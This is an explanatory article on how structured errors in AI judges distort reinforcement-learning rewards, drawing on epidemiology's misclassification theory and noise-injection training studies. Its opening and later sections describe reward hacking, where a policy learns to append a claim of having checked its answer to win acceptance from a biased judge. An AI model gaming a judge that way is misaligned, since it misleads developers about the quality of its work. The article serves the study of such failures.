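# Structured errors in AI judges and how they bias reinforcement learning rewards

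## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or a simple program, but now it is often a second language model, which researchers call a judge. They call the model being trained the policy.

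The simplest measure of a judge's quality is how often its verdicts agree with a trusted grader's. A judge with 90% accuracy errs on one response in ten. But two judges with the same accuracy can train very different models. Suppose one judge errs at random, while the other errs only by accepting bad responses that end with a claim to have checked the answer. The random errors don't teach the policy any particular habit, but under the second judge the policy can learn to add that claim to any response and be rewarded for bad work. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

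Real AI judges have biases of this kind, such as favouring long answers, certain styles, answers in a particular position in a pair, or text like their own. The way a verdict is used to update the policy determines how much damage these biases do, and whether a test that adds purely random errors to the rewards would reveal that damage.

### Why use a judge at all

Some tasks need no judge. A program can compare the last line of a maths solution with an answer key, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. These rule-based checkers are cheap, and they have worked very well for training models to reason. But nobody has an answer key for a short story or a piece of medical advice, and as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, point out, the method does not carry over easily to work whose quality no program can check directly.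 The developers of *Thomson* (2026) split the labour in the obvious way: they use judges for open-ended qualities and keep checkers wherever a program can settle the outcome. ("Verifier" is the wider word, covering judges and rule-based checkers alike.)

Learned reward models are an older solution to the same problem. Developers collect many human choices between pairs of responses and train a network to predict them. The network gives each new response a single number, without stated criteria. A judge follows written instructions and produces its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. The two categories overlap, since developers also train judges to score responses and often call them "generative reward models". In *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, the developers combine rules, learned reward models and judges. They regard rules as precise but limited to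 what a deterministic rule can express, and judges as harder to exploit but more variable in their scores.

A judge can also shape the reward indirectly, by labelling the pairs used to train a reward model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes this from direct use, in which the judge's output is itself the reward. In direct use, the judge's mistakes enter the policy's reward without passing through another model.

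### What the judge hands over

The simplest verdict is yes or no. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which covers the training of the model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, the judge compares the policy's output with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if the output is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. Other judges give a grade. Liu and colleagues use judges that score each response from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, they average the grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it, so 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4.

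A rubric breaks the grade into parts. The idea comes from educational testing, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that score several dimensions on a scale from "atomic" ones, in which every criterion is a small yes-or-no question. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum,

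$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Weights can be negative. *EvoRubrics* (2026) divides the total by the highest score a response could reach. Take a made-up rubric for a medical question: 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care, 2 for plain language, and minus 4 for recommending a drug the patient cannot take. A response that names the diagnosis in plain language but recommends the drug earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 out of a possible 10, or 0.3. If the judge overlooks the drug, the reward is 0.7. A rubric therefore doesn't remove judge error; it divides the error among criteria, each of which moves the reward by its own weight.

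Finally, a judge can choose between two responses. Liu and colleagues turn such choices into a reward by comparing every response in a group with every other and taking the share of comparisons it wins. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, with 28 pairs for eight responses, and training took about six times as long as with single grades on the same hardware. Some judges combine scores and comparisons, such as the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, which reasons about two responses and gives each a helpfulness score, along with a score for their ranking.

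These methods have quickly become common practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (late 2024) describes having the model vote on its own answers to open-ended questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argued for rubric rewards where no checker exists, and later that year *DR Tulu* (2025) used a separate weighted rubric for each question to train a model that searches for sources and writes long answers from them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics and has the policy itself act as the judge, training its judging and its answering together. Shan and Shao list nineteen rubric-based methods for text, agents, images and audio.

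### One training step

Eight of those nineteen methods use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and a ninth extends it. It is also the algorithm behind most research on judge errors. A step begins with one prompt, to which the policy writes a group of $G$ different responses; Liu and colleagues use eight. The judge gives each response a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

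$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage of response $i$. The update makes the words of that response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on how much changes in the words' probabilities can count in a single update keeps the steps small.

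Every word in a response gets the same advantage. The judge may have accepted the response for its argument, but the update also makes its opening phrase, layout and other features more likely. Over many groups, the effects on these other features average out if the features are unrelated to the verdict.

Suppose two of eight responses are good and six are bad, and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the advantages when every verdict is right and when one is wrong.

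| | All verdicts right | One bad response accepted | One good response rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with reward 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Advantage of each accepted response | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of each rejected response | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

One wrong acceptance changes the advantages of all eight responses. The wrongly accepted response goes from −0.58 to +1.29. The two good responses lose a quarter of their advantage, and the five remaining bad ones fall from −0.58 to −0.77 although the judge graded them correctly. A third of the group's total positive advantage now goes to a bad response.

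The effect is worse when all eight responses to a prompt are bad. If the judge rejects them all, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge mistakenly accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that a yes-or-no verdict can produce in a group of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps between graded scores, so eight responses that score between 6.9 and 7.1 can receive advantages as large as eight that score between 3 and 9. If the judge would have ordered those close scores differently on a second reading, the policy is learning from noise. The *Thomson* developers screen their judges for this by comparing the spread of scores between responses with the judge's own variability. Gupta and Joshi list two relevant variants of the algorithm. Dr. GRPO drops the standard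 deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every response has the same reward.

### The KL penalty

Many training set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Shan and Shao give the usual objective, in which training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The KL divergence averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a response that has become ten times as likely, this logarithm is about 2.3, which contributes 2.3β to the penalty before averaging.

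The KL penalty is the same for a tenfold rise in the probability of a sound answer as for a tenfold rise in the probability of a phrase that the judge happens to like. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty by default (β = 0) because it brought no improvement, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports training runs without it.

### Counting a judge's errors

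The judge reward is the reward the AI judge gives a response, and the true reward is what an error-free grader of the developers' intended goal would give it. Nobody can observe the true reward for open-ended work, so researchers use a stand-in, such as grades from experts or a much stronger model.

Whether a response is good depends on the chosen goal. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached through faulty steps, which is good if the goal is correct answers and bad if the goal is valid reasoning. They also distinguish a judge that misapplies a rubric from a rubric with the wrong criteria, because a better judge fixes only the first problem. Both problems produce errors relative to the true reward.

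With yes-or-no verdicts there are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is a bad response that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a good response that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses rejected. Medicine and epidemiology mostly quote the complements. Sensitivity is the share of good responses accepted, and specificity is the share of bad responses rejected. Youden's index, written $J$, combines them:

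$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. A judge that tosses a coin has a $J$ of 0, and a judge whose verdicts tend to be backwards has a negative $J$. Here are two invented judges, one strict and one lenient, grading the same 1,000 responses, of which 250 are good.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses accepted (of 250) | 150 | 250 |
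| Bad responses accepted (of 750) | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| $J$ | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the strict judge from the lenient one. It also shifts during training, because it depends on what share of the responses are good. When the policy improves until 750 of 1,000 responses are good, the strict judge's accuracy falls to 70% and the lenient judge's rises to 97%, though neither judge's error rates have changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a measured false-positive rate of 33.6% and false-negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90.

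### What cancels within a group

$J$ matters to training because of a short piece of algebra. On average, a bad response earns the false-positive rate, and a good response earns the sensitivity, which equals the false-positive rate plus $J$. So, with a true reward of 0 or 1,

$$\text{average judge reward}=\text{false-positive rate}+J\times\text{true reward}.$$

The first term is the same for every response in the group, so it raises the group's mean as much as it raises each reward. Subtracting the mean in the advantage formula removes this term and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. The cancellation holds only on average, because in any one group a single wrong verdict still changes every advantage, as in the worked example.

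With graded scores, too, anything added equally to every response in a group cancels out. A judge that gives every response two points too many trains the same policy as one that doesn't, unless the extra points push scores to the top of the scale and erase the differences between them. Being a point harsher on legal questions than on recipes does no harm on its own, because no group contains both.

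The algebra assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad. Errors that meet this condition are random. An error is structured if its probability also depends on some other feature of the response or the question. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise and a bias term that depends on the response. Any bias shared by all eight responses drops out, but the part that differs between them stays in the advantage, where the algorithm cannot distinguish it from quality. For example, the judge described earlier accepts any bad response that ends with a claim to have checked the answer. If it scores eight bad responses and two of them make the claim, those two get advantages of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58,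 the same advantages that two good responses and six bad ones would get with a perfect judge.

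## Differential and nondifferential misclassification in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have studied a version of this problem since at least the 1950s. They often compare how common a disease is in different groups using a test that is sometimes wrong. *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (Bross, 1954) gives the example of a large mental-health survey. Psychiatrists can't examine every respondent, so the researchers hand out a questionnaire, pick a cut-off score and count everyone on one side of it as having a problem. This misclassifies some healthy people as ill and some ill people as healthy. Using an AI judge is a similar compromise, since it replaces an expensive examination with a cheap test.

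Epidemiologists call these mistakes misclassification. If a test has the same error rates in each group, misclassification usually just blurs a comparison between the groups, but if the rates differ, it can reverse the comparison.

### The two definitions

Misclassification of a disease is nondifferential if the test has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in all the groups being compared, and differential if either rate differs between groups. The same definition applies to any yes-or-no outcome. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, apply it to drug trials in which a questionnaire is used to determine who has improved. The errors are nondifferential if the questionnaire correctly classifies the same proportion of improved patients in the drug and placebo groups, and the same proportion of patients who did not improve.

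Differential errors often come from unequal attention. Suppose doctors suspect that a solvent used in a factory damages the liver, so they order scans for the factory's workers for even minor complaints. They will find mild cases that they would miss in other people, and probably raise more false alarms too. The workers will seem to have more liver disease even if the solvent is harmless. *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives an example in which the exposed group is checked less. Women who work night shifts may attend breast cancer screening less often, so doctors may miss more of their cancers.

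Studies can also misclassify who was exposed. Many start with people who have a disease, find comparable people who don't, and ask both groups about their past. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) point out in their guidance for the European Food Safety Authority, *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, that lung cancer patients may recall their smoking differently from healthy people. This is called recall bias, and its direction is hard to predict. According to IARC, patients may remember more accurately because they have been searching for an explanation, or report less accurately because smoking carries a stigma.

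### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true shares of ill people in two groups, and let the test have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate $f$ in both. The algebra is the same as for the judge reward, with a group's disease rate in place of a single response's true reward:

$$\text{measured rate}_1=f+J\,p_1$$

Group 2 has the same formula with $p_2$. Subtracting one from the other removes $f$ and leaves

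$$\text{measured difference}=J\,(p_1-p_2).$$

Cappelleri and Chambers use a hypothetical trial in which 80% of patients respond to a drug and 40% to a placebo. If a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 is used to identify responders, it will classify 76% of the drug group and 48% of the placebo group as responders. The measured difference is 28 points, which is 0.7 times the true difference of 40 points.

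Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, found this formula somewhat reassuring. The measured difference can't exceed the true one, and it has the same sign as long as each kind of error affects fewer than half the people at risk of it. A researcher can therefore trust the direction of a difference knowing only that the test's error rates are the same in both groups and below one half. But a smaller difference is harder to detect, so a study may miss a real effect.

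Researchers can also misclassify who belongs to which group, for example by recording smokers as nonsmokers. With two groups of equal size and a 10% rate for every kind of error, the multiplier falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Something similar happens with AI responses when identifying the feature of interest requires a classifier. A program can count words accurately, but one that sorts answers into confident and hesitant will misclassify some.

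The $J$ rule applies to differences, not to the ratios that epidemiologists often report. In Cappelleri and Chambers's trial, a questionnaire that misses half of all responders but has no false positives would give response rates of 40% and 20% instead of the true 80% and 40%. The difference is halved, but the ratio is still 2. Training depends on the difference, because the group-relative advantage is calculated by first subtracting the group's mean.

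### Unequal error rates add a false difference

Now let each group $j$ have its own false-positive rate $f_j$ and false-negative rate $n_j$. False positives push the group's measured rate up and false negatives push it down. Their net effect is the signed bias,

$$b_j=f_j\,(1-p_j)-n_j\,p_j,$$

and the measured rate is simply $p_j+b_j$. The difference between the groups is therefore

$$\text{measured difference}=(p_1-p_2)+(b_1-b_2).$$

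*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies this identity to automatic scoring of language models. It traces the underlying result to Bross and to *Bias due to misclassification in the estimation of relative risk* (Copeland, Checkoway and colleagues, 1977).

To put invented numbers on the night-shift example, suppose 2.0% of night workers and 1.6% of day workers have breast cancer, and doctors find 70% of the cancers among night workers and 90% among day workers, with no false positives. The recorded rates are 1.40% and 1.44%, so night work looks slightly protective even though night workers' true rate is a quarter higher. The signed biases are −0.60 and −0.16 percentage points, and the difference between them, −0.44 points, more than cancels the true difference of 0.40 points.

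The identity also holds when the error rates are equal. The gap in signed bias is then $-(1-J)(p_1-p_2)$, which has the opposite sign to the true difference and, for any $J$ above zero, is too small to cancel it. When the rates are unequal, part of the gap does not depend on the true difference. If 10% of each group is ill and the false-positive rates are 5% and 15%, disease prevalence will appear 9 percentage points higher in the second group than in the first, and collecting more data will not remove this error.

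A sensitivity gap of the same size would produce a difference of only 1 point in this example, because it affects only the 10% who are ill. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, used realistic error rates for medical screening and attributed most of the bias to false positives, especially to the difference in false-positive rates between the two groups. Likewise, when nine in ten AI answers to hard questions are wrong, a difference in how often the judge accepts wrong answers should matter far more than an equal difference in how often it rejects right ones.

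### When equal error rates still mislead

Nondifferential error is certain to bias a result toward zero only under further conditions. Epidemiologists often treat this bias as a general rule and infer that the true effect must be at least as large as the measured one. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020) note in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* that researchers often assert the rule when discussing their results, although it needs those conditions.

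The rule describes only the average over many studies. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised a 1% risk of disease to 1.5%. Their test for exposure had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 for ill and healthy people alike. Over 10,000 repetitions, the measured risk ratio averaged 1.28, which is closer to 1 (no effect) than the true 1.5, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the individual studies overestimated the effect, and another 9% made the exposure look protective. When the starting risk was 10% rather than 1%, so that each study had ten times as many cases, both kinds of error almost disappeared. The simulated errors were in the exposure, but IARC gives the same warning about errors in the outcome. A group of eight responses is a very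 small study, so chance matters even more there.

The rates also have to be exactly equal, and Jurek and colleagues warn that small departures from equality can cause substantial bias away from zero. This matters most when the true difference is small. If about half of each group is ill, false-positive rates of 20% and 24% create a false difference of about 2 points, enough to reverse a true difference of 1 point in the opposite direction.

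Dependent errors are more troublesome. Errors are dependent if a mistake about a person's exposure changes the chance of a mistake about their disease. In a hypothetical survey, 20% of people have been exposed to a chemical, 20% are ill, and the two are unrelated. One respondent in ten ticks "yes" to everything. The false-positive rate for illness is then 10% among both exposed and unexposed people, so the errors are nondifferential. Yet about 49% of those who report exposure also report illness, compared with 20% of those who don't, because the people who tick every box are counted as both exposed and ill. Gullen and colleagues left this case open and suspected that no "nice" formula existed for it.

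Penning de Vries and colleagues show that errors that are both dependent and differential can reverse an apparent association. They used data on 33,007 people who had had a heart attack. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a second heart attack within a year were about 43% lower among those taking statins. The researchers then simulated errors in the records of both the drug and the outcome. In an analysis that ignored those errors, the odds were 12% higher among statin users. Similar errors could occur when one AI model labels each response both for "cites evidence" and for "correct", because a single invented reference could make both labels wrong.

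The rule can also fail when there are more than two categories. Suppose a third of workers have no exposure to a dust, a third have medium exposure and a third have high exposure, and only high exposure is dangerous, raising the risk of disease from 10% to 40%. If the records list 30% of the highly exposed workers as medium, the medium group's apparent risk rises to about 17%, and medium exposure looks harmful when it isn't. IARC warns of this pattern and adds that such errors can change the direction of a trend across categories unless the true risk rises steadily with exposure. Gullen and colleagues had guessed that their reassuring results would also hold for finer classifications of disease.

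A judge that gives grades can rank two styles of answer in the wrong order even when its errors are nondifferential, meaning that they depend only on an answer's true grade. Suppose answers in one style always deserve a 5, while answers in another deserve a 3 half the time and an 8 the other half, for an average of 5.5. A judge that grades the 3s and 5s correctly but gives the 8s a 6 will average 5 for the first style and 4.5 for the second.

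Group-level data can reverse the rule. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) considers researchers who know only what share of each population was exposed and what share fell ill. Suppose exposure raises the risk of illness from 10% to 80%, or 70 points. One population has 20% exposed and 24% ill, and the other has 90% exposed and 73% ill. A test for exposure with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 would report exposures of 32% and 74%. With data on individuals, the researchers would measure a risk difference of about 42 points. With only the totals, they would attribute a 49-point rise in illness to a 42-point rise in exposure and calculate a risk difference of 117 points, which is impossible. The error divides the true slope by $J$ instead of shrinking it. Because the error is in the exposure, the AI counterpart would be using a faulty classifier to estimate how often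 each of several models cites sources, then plotting the models' accuracy against those estimates.

Researchers often control for a background variable, for instance by comparing smokers and nonsmokers of the same age. Greenland (1980), in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates*, shows that when this variable is misclassified, some of its distorting effect remains. For example, if someone compares long and short answers to equally hard questions but has mislabelled the difficulty of some questions, the comparison only partly removes the effect of difficulty. Greenland also found that both differential and nondifferential misclassification tend to distort how much an effect seems to vary between subgroups.

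### From patients to responses

The same ideas apply to AI judges, with responses in place of patients. The judge is the test, and the outcome is whether a response is correct. The groups are responses that differ in some feature, such as length.

Suppose that 50% of short answers and 45% of long answers are correct. Two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.9 for short and long answers. The uniform judge accepts 25% of wrong answers, whatever their length. The length-biased judge accepts 10% of wrong short answers and 40% of wrong long ones.

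| | Truth | Uniform judge | Length-biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, short answers | | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| False-positive rate, long answers | | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Short answers correct or accepted | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Long answers correct or accepted | 45% | 54.25% | 62.5% |
| Short minus long | +5 points | +3.25 points | −12.5 points |
| Accuracy, with equal numbers of each | | 82.1% | 81.8% |

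The uniform judge has a $J$ of 0.65, so it shrinks the 5-point advantage of short answers to 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 points. The length-biased judge has no net bias on short answers, because its false positives and false negatives cancel. On long answers its signed bias is +17.5 points, which turns the 5-point advantage for short answers into a 12.5-point advantage for long ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the two judges. Their overall false-positive rates are also close, at 25% and just under 26%.

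The uniform judge makes substantial errors and is systematically lenient, accepting more than half of all answers when fewer than half are correct. Systematic errors need not be differential, however. A judge can be badly and consistently wrong in one direction and still rank short and long answers correctly on average, as long as it is equally wrong about both. Developers who learn that a judge is too lenient therefore need to check whether it is more lenient toward some responses than others.

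Whether an error is differential also depends on how the answers are grouped. The length-biased judge's errors are differential when long answers are compared with short ones, but nondifferential when answers in British spelling are compared with answers in American spelling, provided length is distributed the same way in both groups. Random error, as defined earlier, is nondifferential for every grouping. A structured error may look harmless in one comparison and do great damage in another, so a validation study has to report which feature it checked.

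A judge's errors can differ with a feature such as length even if the judge ignores that feature. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of near misses and 10% of hopeless answers, regardless of length. If three-quarters of the wrong long answers are near misses but only a quarter of the wrong short ones are, its false-positive rates are 32.5% for long answers and 17.5% for short ones. Telling the judge to ignore length wouldn't change these rates, because it already ignores length. IARC and Jurek and colleagues both warn of a similar effect in epidemiology, where cutting a continuous measurement of exposure into categories can turn nondifferential error into differential error.

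Mixed grading systems can also produce differential misclassification. Crayton studied a scorer that applies rules first and passes ambiguous responses to a language model, and pointed out that a group's bias depends both on each part's errors and on how often the group's responses go to each part. Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and a judge accepts 30%, regardless of length. If 60% of wrong long answers go to the judge but only 20% of wrong short ones do, the combined false-positive rates are 18.8% for long answers and 7.6% for short ones.

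### Evidence from scoring language models

Crayton's study tests the idea on real model outputs. Six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Each question came in six conditions with different wording or conversational pressure, such as a neutral request to reconsider or a confident assertion that the thing exists. The automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported factual claim, so a false positive is a response it wrongly marked as making one. For reference labels, Crayton used another language model, Mistral Large 3, with a written rubric.

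In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the reference 92.4% of the time. Its $F_1$ score, a standard measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive verdicts that are right, was 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. $F_1$ can hide this because it leaves out the negatives that the scorer gets right. In the condition with the highest rate, the scorer wrongly flagged 7 of 21 clean responses but caught all 27 unsupported claims, so its $F_1$ there was still about 0.89.

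Those rates are based on few responses, and a statistical test did not reject equal false-positive rates across all six conditions (p = 0.105). Stronger evidence comes from a separate sample of 300 matched cases, in which the same model faced the same question under different follow-up prompts. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing certainty that the model knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. With the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to +7.8), so there may be no effect. The scorer overstated the increase by 7.0 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). A second reference model also gave an increase of 2.3 points.

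Of two other comparisons, one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. No comparison reversed direction, and without human labels nobody can be sure that the reference models were right. Still, equal error rates would on average have made the 2.3-point difference look smaller, whereas the scorer made it look four times as large. Chance aside, this suggests that the scorer's errors differed between the two prompts.

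## Training on rewards with random errors

The effects of random errors on training are the easiest to trace, because these errors don't give extra reward to any particular phrase, length or style. In theory, they mainly slow learning, as long as the judge is better than chance. Several experiments support this, and in some, even very high error rates seem harmless. But those results depend heavily on how the researchers added the errors and which model they trained.

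### Why the signal shrinks by J

With random errors, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves an average gap of $J$ between good and bad responses, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 produces updates that are half as strong on average.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the judge too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the effect. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are bad. The judge accepts a share $q=\text{sensitivity}-Jp$ of all responses, and in a large group the rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantage of good responses therefore exceeds that of bad ones by

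$$\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

A judge that wrongly accepts 25% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 25% of good ones has a $J$ of 0.5. If half the responses are bad, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for both this judge and a perfect one, and the gap falls from 2 with the perfect judge to 1 with the noisy one. If 90% are bad, the perfect judge accepts 10% of responses and the noisy one accepts 30%, and the gap falls by about two thirds, from 3.3 to 1.1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes this judge's errors shrink the gap more on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always gets right.

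To predict a whole training run, Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a choice between a few recurring ways of answering. With one right way and one wrong way, the bad share changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ has a fixed sign, so $J$ alone determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, the bad share shrinks toward zero. If $J$ is exactly zero, the policy drifts without systematic progress, and if $J$ is below zero, bad responses take over. Rad and colleagues summarize the first case as "rate, not fate": noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. The equation describes the average effect of many small updates, and it offers no help with a prompt that the policy never answers correctly, because there is nothing to reinforce.

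They estimate that a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. But their formulas imply that the delay grows as the policy improves. When almost every response is good, a perfect judge's $\sigma$ becomes very small, and dividing by it gives the rare bad response a large negative advantage. False negatives prevent this, because the judge keeps rejecting some good responses and $\sigma$ stays well above zero. Late in training, the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only $1/t$ with them. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many steps with false negatives, compared with about three times as many without them.

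### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true reward, and they then randomly flipped verdicts at chosen error rates, independently for each response. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Each run made two passes through the data, and they ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

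| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ mattered as predicted. The gains were also roughly proportional to $J$, with 73% of the clean gain at 0.7 and an average of 31% across the two settings at 0.3. None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say that two passes are too few to tell whether they would. The experiment therefore supports the "rate" part of their slogan but doesn't settle the "fate" part.

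In the two settings with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The $J/\sigma$ formula explains this better than the late-stage rates do. Rad and colleagues connect the result to those rates, but the rates favour a judge with no false negatives. At the start, about 87% of responses are bad. The strict judge, which makes only false negatives, accepts about 4% of all responses, and the lenient judge, which makes only false positives, accepts about 74%. Because the strict judge rarely accepts a response, each acceptance gets a large advantage, and the formula gives a gap between good and bad responses of about 1.5, against 0.7 for the lenient judge. In actual groups of eight the difference is smaller, about 0.75 against 0.60, because the strict judge rejects every response in most groups and the policy learns nothing from them.

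By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives when more than half of the responses are good. So the claim that false positives do more harm probably holds for tasks that the policy mostly fails, but not for random errors in general.

Two other studies fit the theory, with some exceptions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, with random false positives or false negatives at rates of 20% and 50%. These runs lagged behind clean training but mostly reached a similar final score, though Gupta and Joshi note that one model ended lower when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors, from unit tests too weak to catch some wrong programs. The tests still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones,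 so $J$ was above zero and, under the theory, wrong programs should have become rarer. They did in one of three model families, and they did not become more common in the other two.

### Flipping whole groups or single responses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model could tolerate random errors in a large share of its rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction rather than with a group's mean. They flipped the rewards of all four responses to a random selection of the questions. When they did this for 40% of the questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, training collapsed.

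Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out why learning can survive this kind of noise in GRPO. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If the probability of a flip is $f$, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A-fA=(1-2f)A.$$

When 40% of groups have flipped rewards, 60 in every 100 push the policy the right way and 40 push it the wrong way. The net effect is that of 20 correct groups, so the multiplier is 0.2. This equals the judge's $J$, because both of its error rates are 0.4 and $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$.

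Flipping the verdict on each response separately, at the same rate, gives the same $J$ but noisier training. If all eight verdicts in a group of bad responses flip together, the rewards are still equal and the policy learns nothing, just as it would from correct verdicts. If each verdict flips separately with a 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that the judge accepts at least one response. If it accepts exactly one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. The errors favour no particular kind of response, so their effects cancel over many groups, but in the meantime they push the policy in random directions.

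Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of flips, all at a rate of 10%. They trained two models on 374 short Python tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Each response's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. The table shows the best score on 90 held-out tasks, graded without noise.

| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
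| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

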